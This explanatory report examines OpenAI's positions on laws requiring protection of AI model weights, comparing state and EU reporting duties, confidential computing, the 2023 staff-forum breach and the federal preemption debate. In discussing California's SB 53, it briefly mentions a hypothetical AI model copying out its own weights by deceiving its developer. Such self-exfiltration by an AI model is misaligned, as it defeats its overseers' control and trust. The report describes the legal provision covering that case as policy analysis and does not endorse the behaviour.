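# OpenAI's position on laws requiring the protection of AI model weights

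## What model weights are and what the laws require of those who hold them

Model weights are the numbers, stored in files, that training produces and that an AI model uses to compute its output. OpenAI, the American company that develops ChatGPT, holds some of the most valuable weights. Since 2024 it has taken public positions on how developers should protect weights, whether the law should require that protection, and whether the federal government or the states should write the law. These questions are separate, because a company can favor strong security but oppose a law requiring it, or favor such a law but want only Congress to pass it.

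### What a thief gets

A large language model turns text into numbers, uses arithmetic to combine them with other numbers called weights, layer after layer, and turns the result into a prediction of what comes next. Training slowly adjusts the weights until the predictions are good.

Training accounts for much of a model's cost. The state laws described below apply to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need nearly four months. Copying the trained weights takes far less time. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours.

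Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. A thief still has to pay for chips to run it, though far fewer than training took, and can then use it outside the developer's monitoring or retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copy. The thief does not, however, get the know-how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, contrasts this know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents and people's heads and some of which can leak in a short conversation, with weights, which form a single digital artifact. That is probably one reason legislators have found it easy to write clauses about weights.

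*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the standard work on who might steal model weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals, mostly after money, to state operations with enormous resources. Insiders are a separate concern because they already have some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker noted that some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centers.

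RAND's report also supplied the yardstick that the field now uses. Each of its five security levels corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort.
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

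The top level is still partly an aspiration. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in May 2026 to turn it into concrete requirements for data centers, claims only that the security posture it describes "could plausibly thwart" such operations. None of the American laws discussed here refers to a RAND level.

### Three kinds of duty

A legislature can set a security standard for model weights, so that a developer with weak security breaks the law even if nothing is stolen. It can instead require the developer to publish a security plan and follow it, which lets the developer decide how strong the plan is. It can also require the developer to report a theft, which doesn't prevent the theft but lets the authorities respond and warn others.

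| Law | Standard of protection | Own security plan | Report of a theft | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes | Yes | If it raised the risk of critical harm | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | No | Yes | Only if death or bodily injury results | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | No | Yes | Only if death or bodily injury results | Starts January 1, 2027 |
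| SB 315, Illinois | No | Yes, from 2028 | Only if death or bodily injury results | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Report to regulator before release | Serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary, but with a binding law behind it |

California's SB 1047 contained all three duties. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed administrative, technical and physical safeguards "reasonably designed to prevent unauthorized access", according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The bill's definition of a safety incident, quoted in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights when it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", meaning mass casualties or comparably grave damage.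 Developers would have had to report such incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and the final version of *SB 1047* would also have authorized the Attorney General to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's requirement for a plan but dropped its standard of protection. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must address, among other subjects, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Unreleased" presumably means that the developer has not published the files, so the weights behind a popular chatbot would count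 even though millions of people use it. The law has applied since January 1, 2026.

SB 53 sets no minimum for those practices, so a developer can comply by describing modest security measures and following them. The developer may also redact the published version to protect its own cybersecurity, which is sensible but leaves outsiders less to judge. It may not make a materially false statement about whether it follows the plan. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers kept to their own protocols, but the enacted text has no such requirement.

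New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole original article and repeats California's clause on unreleased weights word for word. It requires somewhat more explanation than California's law, since a New York plan must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California plan need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. A developer that breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

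Illinois came next. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed on July 6, 2026, has the same clause on weights, but the duty to have a plan begins only in 2028. That duty comes with an annual audit by an independent third party, which California does not require. The auditor must see the unredacted plan and assess the developer's internal controls. This is the closest any of the three states comes to requiring an outsider to check how well a company guards its weights, but the auditor measures the company against the statute and the company's own plan, and neither contains a required level of security.

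The EU Code of Practice, a detailed guide for developers of general-purpose models, sets a standard for security. Under its sixth commitment, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers that sign must give their models, and the physical infrastructure behind them, "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", so that the risk from unauthorized release, unauthorized access and model theft is acceptable. The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it exempts a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. "Adequate" is vague, but the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) narrows it a little, because signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art".

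Signing the Code is optional. Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act, the binding law that the Code interprets, but they may show by other means that they do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

### One theft, worked through

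Suppose that in early December 2026, a developer large enough that all of these laws apply to it discovers from its logs that someone has copied the complete weights of its best model. Nobody has been harmed, and nobody knows who copied them. Whom must the developer tell, and how soon?

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The clause on weights covers unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration (copying the data out), but only where the event "results in death or bodily injury", so it does not require a developer to report a theft of weights that injures no one. The condition applies to all three acts, because they share one object, the weights, and the condition comes after that object. An official analysis by the California State Assembly gives the definition in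 the same words.

SB 53's faster deadline does not cover such a theft either. A developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident, even if a foreign intelligence service took the weights. A separate clause could require a report if the model copied out its own weights by deceiving its developer, since that clause requires materially increased catastrophic risk but does not require injury.

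The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1, but they won't change the answer for this developer. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use California's definition of what must be reported, including its injury condition. New York requires reports to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois requires them to its emergency management agency and Attorney General. Readers can easily miss the injury condition in summaries of these laws. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists "certain unauthorized access to frontier-model weights" as reportable, and only the word "certain" hints at the condition.

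SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report the theft to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. The developer could have argued that the theft did not "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm because it didn't know who held the copy. That argument seems weak for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

In Europe the developer would most likely have to report the theft to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. Signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The theft of all of a frontier model's weights would presumably count as serious, since the Code's security commitment names model theft as one of the risks it aims to contain. A Californian company would therefore report a theft to officials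 in Brussels but might not report it to officials in Sacramento.

The developer could still have other duties under contracts with customers, for instance, or under data-breach laws if personal records were stolen along with the weights. The California duty could also arise later if someone used the stolen copy to injure people, but the developer would then have to connect the injury to the copy, which is difficult when it does not know who has it.

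One argument for the injury condition is that "unauthorized access" on its own might cover an engineer who opened the wrong folder. Another is that a state emergency office can do little about a copied file. But an earlier New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act would have excluded fewer cases. It counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 had. That test leaves out the engineer's mistake but still covers theft by a spy. New York dropped the test when it adopted California's wording.

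### Who can override a state law

Federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which ranks federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, with a clause barring states from regulating something, or by implication, when a state law conflicts with a federal one. Either way, preemption requires a federal law, which a president cannot enact. An executive order directs federal agencies, and an agency can override a state only with power Congress has given it.

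In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The order does not itself preempt any state law, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that state requirements still bind them. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be impliedly preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*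 (2026) recounts these moves and notes that none is a statute.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those areas match the published plans, audits and theft reports in the state laws above. The bill does not clearly cover state laws that set a minimum standard of protection for weights, which no state has passed. In November 2026 Trahan called for changing the bill to let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, and her party takes control of the House in January. Until Congress passes a law, SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on schedule unless a court blocks them.

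### OpenAI's position from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI proposed six security measures to protect advanced AI, including model weights. That August it opposed SB 1047 in a letter arguing that the federal government, rather than California, should set the rules for frontier models. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws. By 2026 it was supporting state laws that match one another as a route to mandatory federal rules, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

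## OpenAI's six security measures and the 2023 breach of its staff forum

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a blog post published on May 3, 2024, proposed six measures for protecting AI systems, above all their weights. OpenAI argued that weights, unlike some other valuable files, must be online to be useful. The owner of a root certificate key, which underpins the certificates that prove websites' identities, can keep it offline permanently and split it so that several people must cooperate to use it. Cryptocurrency holders can also keep their keys offline, in a "cold wallet". But ChatGPT can answer questions only if its weights are on servers that users can reach, and researchers need the weights on their own machines to train a model. The servers also have to decrypt the weights before using them, so a hacker who takes over those servers may be able to copy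 them. OpenAI concluded that ordinary controls, such as network monitoring and limits on access, can provide a robust defense, but that developers also need new ones.

The argument is strongest for models that the public uses. An unreleased model has to be available only to the people working on it, so a developer could isolate it much more strictly. OpenAI partly concedes this later in the post, saying that strict isolation may suit "the most sensitive workloads".

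### Keeping weights encrypted until they reach the chip

OpenAI's most technical proposal is trusted computing for GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network, but a computer must decrypt the file to use it, and then anyone who controls the computer can read it. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted until it is inside a verified processor. The chipmaker NVIDIA sells the best-known version. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and an outside analysis by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the steps by which a weight file gets from storage to the GPU:

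1. The developer encrypts the weights, stores the file and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. A machine in the data center starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the computer whose memory the rest of the computer cannot read.
3. The virtual machine collects signed evidence about its processor, its GPU and its software. The GPU's signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
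4. A verification service compares the evidence with a record of what approved hardware and software should look like. This check is called attestation.
5. If the evidence matches, the key server sends the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory.
6. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again to send them to the GPU, which decrypts them and holds them in plain form behind a hardware firewall.

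A thief who steals the disk gets only encrypted data. So does a hacker who controls the host (the computer's main operating system and management software), because the host handles the weights only in encrypted form. If the hacker replaces the virtual machine's software with an altered version, attestation fails and the key server does not release the key.

Insiders are harder to stop because someone with the authority to approve software can approve a program that copies the weights out, and the hardware will protect that program like any other. Approved software may also contain a flaw that lets an outsider in, and NVIDIA lists such flaws among the risks its design does not cover.

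OpenAI hoped to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that a copy of the file would be useless on anyone else's machines. It acknowledged that the technology's "success is far from given." The first GPUs with confidential computing were only just reaching the market, large models would need more investment in hardware and software, and vulnerabilities had already been found in the equivalent technology for CPUs.

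### How far the technology has come

NVIDIA offers a third generation of confidential computing and has announced that its technology will help Apple expand Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs Apple's AI features on remote servers. Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested one machine with the protection on and off and measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software, though some standard configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13 to 27 percent on a different Blackwell chip. They traced most of the loss to the link between CPU and GPU, since calculations inside the GPU ran at almost full speed, and in one test changing a single setting recovered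 57 percent of the loss. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but its own results show losses of 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load.

Training loses more performance. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent on eight GPUs, but they did not test traffic between servers, which a frontier training run generates in huge amounts. NVIDIA's newest racks join 72 GPUs into one protected unit, far fewer than such a run uses. Developers also use several kinds of chip, and elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a developer's security is only as good as that of the weakest chip and data center it uses.

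The protection itself is also open to doubt. Much of the design is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to piece it together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments, and buyers largely have to trust NVIDIA. They also note that breaking into the confidential virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. Yin and Wang found that customers using several linked GPUs cannot yet fully verify the software that controls the links. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey from November, identifies another risk in side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

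In the most damaging result, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a server's CPU and its memory and extracted the keys that the hardware uses to sign its attestation evidence, SecurityWeek reported. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass attestation, and a key server could then send that machine the key to the weights. Because the attack requires physical access to the server, which a corrupt data-center technician would have, trusted computing still depends on physical security such as guards and locked doors.

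### Isolation, buildings and the other measures

Security specialists often recommend an air gap, usually meaning that a sensitive system has no outside connections. OpenAI calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" because it hides the compromises an AI service must make. Users must be able to reach the service, and engineers must be able to reach the machines to manage them. OpenAI instead proposes that AI systems should be able to work while cut off from the Internet and other untrusted networks, and that the networks used to manage them should meet a similar standard. This is meant to minimize the ways attackers can get in and data can get out. OpenAI accepts that this will not suit Internet-facing tools.

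This is a fair criticism of the word, but OpenAI's alternative isn't precise either. For example, it sets no limit on how much data may leave, although such a limit would be useful because weights are so large. A two-terabyte file would take about six months to transfer over a one-megabit-per-second connection.

OpenAI also rents computers from cloud companies, so it wants strong barriers between tenants, the customers who share a provider's machines. A hacker inside one customer's systems should not be able to reach another customer's weights. The provider's engineers and technicians, and anybody who bribes them or steals their passwords, should also be unable to reach the weights.

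The physical measures, most of them familiar from other high-security sites, include fortified buildings, constant monitoring, a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, and rules that require two people for sensitive work. OpenAI also wants research into checks on hardware suppliers and into remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data center or wipe its data after a suspected intrusion. A kill switch might interrupt a theft, but it could not retrieve a copy that had already been taken.

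The remaining measures are less specific. OpenAI wants auditors to check AI infrastructure against security standards, including new ones written for AI. It expects AI to help defenders sift through security logs, and was already using its own models to do this. Finally, because it assumes any single control can fail, it wants overlapping controls and continuing research into ways around them.

### What OpenAI says it does

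OpenAI doesn't say in the post how much security is enough. It doesn't name a class of attacker that the measures should stop, as RAND does for its security levels, or give a date for adopting any of them. It neither asks for a law nor opposes one. The closest it comes to either is predicting that audits will grow to include "AI-specific security and regulatory standards", and it justifies those audits mainly by developers' need for assurance about their infrastructure suppliers. The post is therefore poor evidence for either side on whether the law should require weight security.

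OpenAI has since described its actual practices in several documents. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), published a month after the post, covers the systems on which the company trains models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the safety framework OpenAI publishes to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, covers security in its third section.

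| | Proposed in May 2024 | Described in June 2024 | Described in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of weights | Until they are loaded on an authorized GPU | Not mentioned | In storage and in transit |
| Staff access | Two-person rules in data centers | Approval by several people, with an expiry date | Approval by several people, multi-factor sign-in, detailed logs |
| Outgoing traffic | Systems able to work offline | Only to listed destinations | Restricted by default where models run |
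| Buildings | Fortification, device bans, kill switches | Not mentioned | Access controls and inspections |
| Outside checks | Audits of AI infrastructure | Penetration test; audit standards still under study | SOC 2 audits, ISO 27001 certification, penetration tests |

The clearest change is in outside checks. In June 2024 OpenAI was still exploring which standards to apply to its research systems, and two years later it had completed audits and held a certificate. However, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are general information security standards, and passing them does not show that a company could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence agency.

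The documents say much less about confidential computing, the leading idea of the 2024 post. The 2026 framework mentions encryption in storage and in transit but not during use, the gap confidential computing is meant to close. In a May 2025 paper on its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security" for its models without saying what the hardware would do. OpenAI may well do more than it discloses, since the framework describes its list of measures as incomplete and OpenAI deliberately left details of how it detects intruders out of the June 2024 account. Still, an outsider can't tell from these documents whether OpenAI has adopted its own proposal.

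OpenAI has said more about how it guards against insiders, whom confidential computing does little to stop. It built an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who may open sensitive storage, and it used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest permission that would let an employee do a job. People checked the suggestions. By 2026 OpenAI was also screening staff and monitoring them for unusual activity. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI says that nobody gets access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that it assesses each new model before deployment because some may be too risky for certain locations. It also allows exceptions to its rules for research if other controls make up for them, but it does not say how often it grants them.

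### The 2023 breach

When OpenAI published its six measures, it had not disclosed an earlier break-in. The New York Times revealed it on July 4, 2024, in a story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two unnamed people familiar with the incident said that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI.

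Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. According to the same two people, the executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The Times also reported that the executives did not consider the breach a national security matter, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no links to another country's government. OpenAI did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

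OpenAI has confirmed part of this on the record. A spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and employees. A photo caption in the same article attributes to OpenAI the claim that the breach did not affect the systems that house its AI tools, but the quoted statement does not include that claim. The evidence for what the hacker took and why executives kept quiet therefore comes largely from two anonymous accounts. The Times did not report how the executives had concluded that the hacker was acting alone, and a hacker with no known ties to a government may still have undiscovered ones.

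After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She rejected his description of its security, including his account of the breach, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". The Times placed the memo after the breach without saying that one caused the other, so her statement does not contradict its report. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that the breach did lead to the memo.

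The two sides also disagree about why Aschenbrenner lost his job. He said that OpenAI had fired him for leaking information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. In a podcast interview quoted in SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024), he said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. Morris cites a different account from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. SecurityWeek thought the memo was the more likely reason but offered no direct evidence. The public record doesn't settle why he was fired, and the reason wouldn't show whether his warning about security was correct.

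### Whether the measures or the laws would have helped

Trusted computing would not have stopped this hacker, because it protects weights and users' data on GPUs, and the forum held staff conversations. Guards at data centers would probably not have helped either. A company cannot isolate a forum as strictly as a training cluster, because employees have to read it from their own computers. But separation between the forum and the AI systems may be why the hacker got no further, assuming the hacker tried. An audit might have found the weakness, and AI that sifts through logs might have caught the intruder, but the news reports do not say how the hacker got in.

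The breach is better evidence of a gap in the 2024 post, which concentrates on weights and says little about protecting the know-how behind them. RAND warned that such know-how can leak through short conversations, and a staff forum stores thousands of them. OpenAI's June 2024 account lists "algorithmic secrets" among the things it must protect, but the controls it describes cover research systems, not office systems. Office systems can also give attackers a way into other systems. In 2026, researchers reached internal systems by combining a forum flaw with a weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026).

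The breach proves very little about the security of the weights themselves. If executives were right about the hacker, one person without a government's help defeated the forum's defenses. That person might still have been unable to copy a model, and a state might be able to reach the AI systems even though the hacker failed to.

The breach is more relevant to disclosure. For about fifteen months between the staff meeting and the story in the Times, law enforcement had no chance to check the executives' judgment about who the hacker was. The state laws would not have changed this even if they had been in force, because their theft clauses, like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, cover weights and not design secrets. If a hacker took the same material today, OpenAI would still have no duty under these laws to report it. Its 2026 framework says that after an incident it will consider whether outreach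 beyond its legal obligations is "advisable", so the decision remains with the company, as it did in 2023.

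## The case for federal rather than state rules

Seven weeks after the Times revealed the breach, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter on August 21.

Kwon supported the bill's aim of making frontier AI safe, but he thought the federal government should write the rules. His letter never mentioned model weights or the bill's cybersecurity clause, so OpenAI's objection to that clause can be inferred only from its objection to the whole bill. The letter doesn't show that OpenAI found the required safeguards too strict. Kwon came closest to the subject when discussing open-source models, whose developers publish the weights. He wrote that the choice between open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules, and that federal authorities manage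 these best.

Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon named the bill's safety and security protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and a new state Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state running them, not to what they would require of a developer. Wiener took this lack of criticism as an admission that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". That doesn't follow, because a company that wants a state to stay out of a field has little reason to go through its bill clause by clause. Wiener also left weight security out of his own list of core provisions, which consisted of safety testing and the ability to shut a model down.

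### National security and expertise

Kwon's main premise was that the most serious AI risks, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, are national security matters. He argued that the White House, the Commerce Department and the defense and intelligence agencies have the knowledge to manage these risks and their international consequences. He added that if states competed with those agencies for the few people who understand the subject, they would dilute the available expertise.

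Wiener replied that making companies test for catastrophic harm could only strengthen national security, and he cited endorsements from retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and former assistant secretary of defense Andrew Weber. This answers the charge that the bill would harm national security, but it does not explain why a state should act rather than the federal government.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he rejected the company's main argument. In his veto message, reproduced by the California State Assembly, he disagreed with "those who say" that California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

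The expertise argument applies to some tasks more than others. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge of how such weapons work, but protecting a file mostly doesn't. The measures OpenAI had proposed in May 2024, such as encryption, isolated networks and audits, are all public. For about two decades, California has also required businesses that hold residents' personal information to maintain reasonable security procedures and practices. SB 1047 would have applied much the same idea to model weights.

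The comparison is limited because criminals commit most ordinary data breaches, while a foreign intelligence service might target a frontier model. Knowing how to stop such a service probably does require secret information, and in 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to share some. But federal agencies can brief a developer on foreign spies whether or not a state requires the developer to protect its weights. The worry about scarce staff is a reasonable objection, to some extent, to the new board, which would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. It is a weaker objection to a security duty that an Attorney General enforces in court, because the state can hire expert witnesses for each case.

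### A patchwork of laws and the threat to leave

Kwon also argued that one federal policy would foster innovation better than "a patchwork of state laws". He compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mainly regulates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told Senator Ted Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", as Tech Policy Press reported.

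The concern is reasonable in principle, because a developer that offers one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state and keep track of the rest. But OpenAI's evidence was a count of bills. Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president of global affairs, reported that 781 AI-related bills had been introduced in the states that year by March. A few days later, Nguyen (2025), in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, counted 893, compared with 734 in all of 2024. Most such bills never become law, and these ranged from sexual deepfakes to software that searches school libraries for objectionable content.

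Many of them fell in areas Kwon had been content to leave to the states. He wrote that states could make "targeted" policies on problems such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, and could help build data centers and power plants. A broad enough federal override would remove part of that role. The New Republic pointed out that California already had laws against employment discrimination and deceptive election deepfakes, which federal preemption of AI laws would make useless.

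So far, the patchwork of state laws on weight security consists of three that use the same clause but set different reporting deadlines and audit rules. These differences add some compliance costs for a large developer, but probably not much, because one security plan can cover all three.

Kwon's warning that companies might leave California drew on a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving their head offices. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and that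 it had not come true.

A company therefore could not escape the bill by relocating. Lofgren also raised the possibility that companies would withdraw their models from California, which would avoid the bill but lose them their customers in the most populous state. Kwon also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave, but the only evidence he gave was the opinions of members of Congress.

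### What became of the federal work

The letter's last premise was that the federal government was already acting. Kwon cited President Biden's executive order on AI, voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other developers had made at the White House in July 2023, and several international declarations. He also listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within the Commerce Department, a statutory basis. The other two, which Congress did not pass, dealt with researchers' access to computing and with AI education, and did not require the protection of model weights.

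Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but wrote that it had not done so and that he doubted it would. He argued that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning, it would never have passed its privacy law, and its residents would have had no protection for their data.

Events since then support him. Nguyen reported in March 2025 that President Trump had rolled back Biden's order and that the bill for the AI Safety Institute had failed. The order had directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report how they protected the weights. Of the federal measures on Kwon's list, it came closest to a legal duty to secure weights, and it was repealed within months of his letter. The institute continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers.

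Kwon could not have known any of this in August 2024, although a presidential election was less than three months away and a new president can revoke a predecessor's order. A company could also prefer federal rules without opposing state ones. Anthropic, the rival developer of the Claude models, disagreed with OpenAI about what a state should do while Congress did nothing. It told California legislators in 2025 that it too would prefer federal rules, but it supported SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

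### The bargain OpenAI offered in March 2025

Kwon had asked for federal rules without describing any. On March 13, 2025, Lehane responded to the White House's request for suggestions for an AI Action Plan by describing a federal arrangement that companies could join voluntarily.

Companies would cooperate with a federal body, perhaps a remodeled AI Safety Institute, on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". They would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and agencies would set up testing facilities on their own secure premises. In return, the companies would get a single point of contact in Washington, classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information they shared. They would also get liability protections, including preemption of state regulations "that focus on frontier model security (e.g., CA SB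 1047)".

Only Congress could provide that last item, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote. The footnote attracted attention nine months later, when Trump was about to sign his executive order against state AI laws. The National Law Review suggested that OpenAI, one of the companies with the most to gain from the order, had already undermined its legal basis.

"Frontier model security" could mean the security of the weights, but since SB 1047 is the example, it more likely covers severe risks from frontier models in general. On either reading, a participating company would have been exempt from a state duty like the one in SB 1047 to safeguard its weights. Lehane wanted the federal body to coordinate technical standards for "safeguarding frontier models", but he did not propose making them mandatory. A company could therefore have joined and avoided the state duty without taking on a federal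 one. SB 1047 had already failed to become law, so the exemption would have mattered for similar later laws.

Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research institute, saw the same gap. He told Nguyen that the proposal "confuses me a little bit", and she noted in her article that OpenAI offered no national framework to replace the state laws it wanted to displace. Ball opposed SB 1047 and had helped write a draft bill, published in the newsletter From the New World, to preempt state laws like it. His confusion is therefore harder to dismiss than a complaint from one of SB 1047's supporters. OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment.

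Congress soon considered a proposal with the same defect, a moratorium on state AI laws, at first for ten years and later for five. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the moratorium would have replaced state regulation aimed at AI "with nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

The best argument for the bargain concerned China. Lehane wrote that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden falls on the American side. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* similarly warned that fragmented and restrictive state laws could let China take the lead in AI. This is a serious point about many kinds of regulation, but competition with China is also partly a reason to require weight security, because a Chinese agency that copied an American model would probably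 gain more than Chinese developers gain from their rivals' compliance costs. Lehane himself listed "the theft of model weights" among the dangers from China.

Lehane was more open to requirements for data centers abroad. The Biden administration's export rule for AI had sorted countries into three tiers, and he wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. He suggested that governments could protect American technology in data centers there by requiring "cybersecurity, model weight security, and personnel security controls", ideally coordinated among the allies, and by banning Chinese equipment. Countries with a record of letting chips leak to China would face stricter conditions. OpenAI was therefore willing to see governments require weight security in some places, but Lehane suggested nothing equivalent for data centers in the United States, although weights stolen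 there would be just as useful to a thief.

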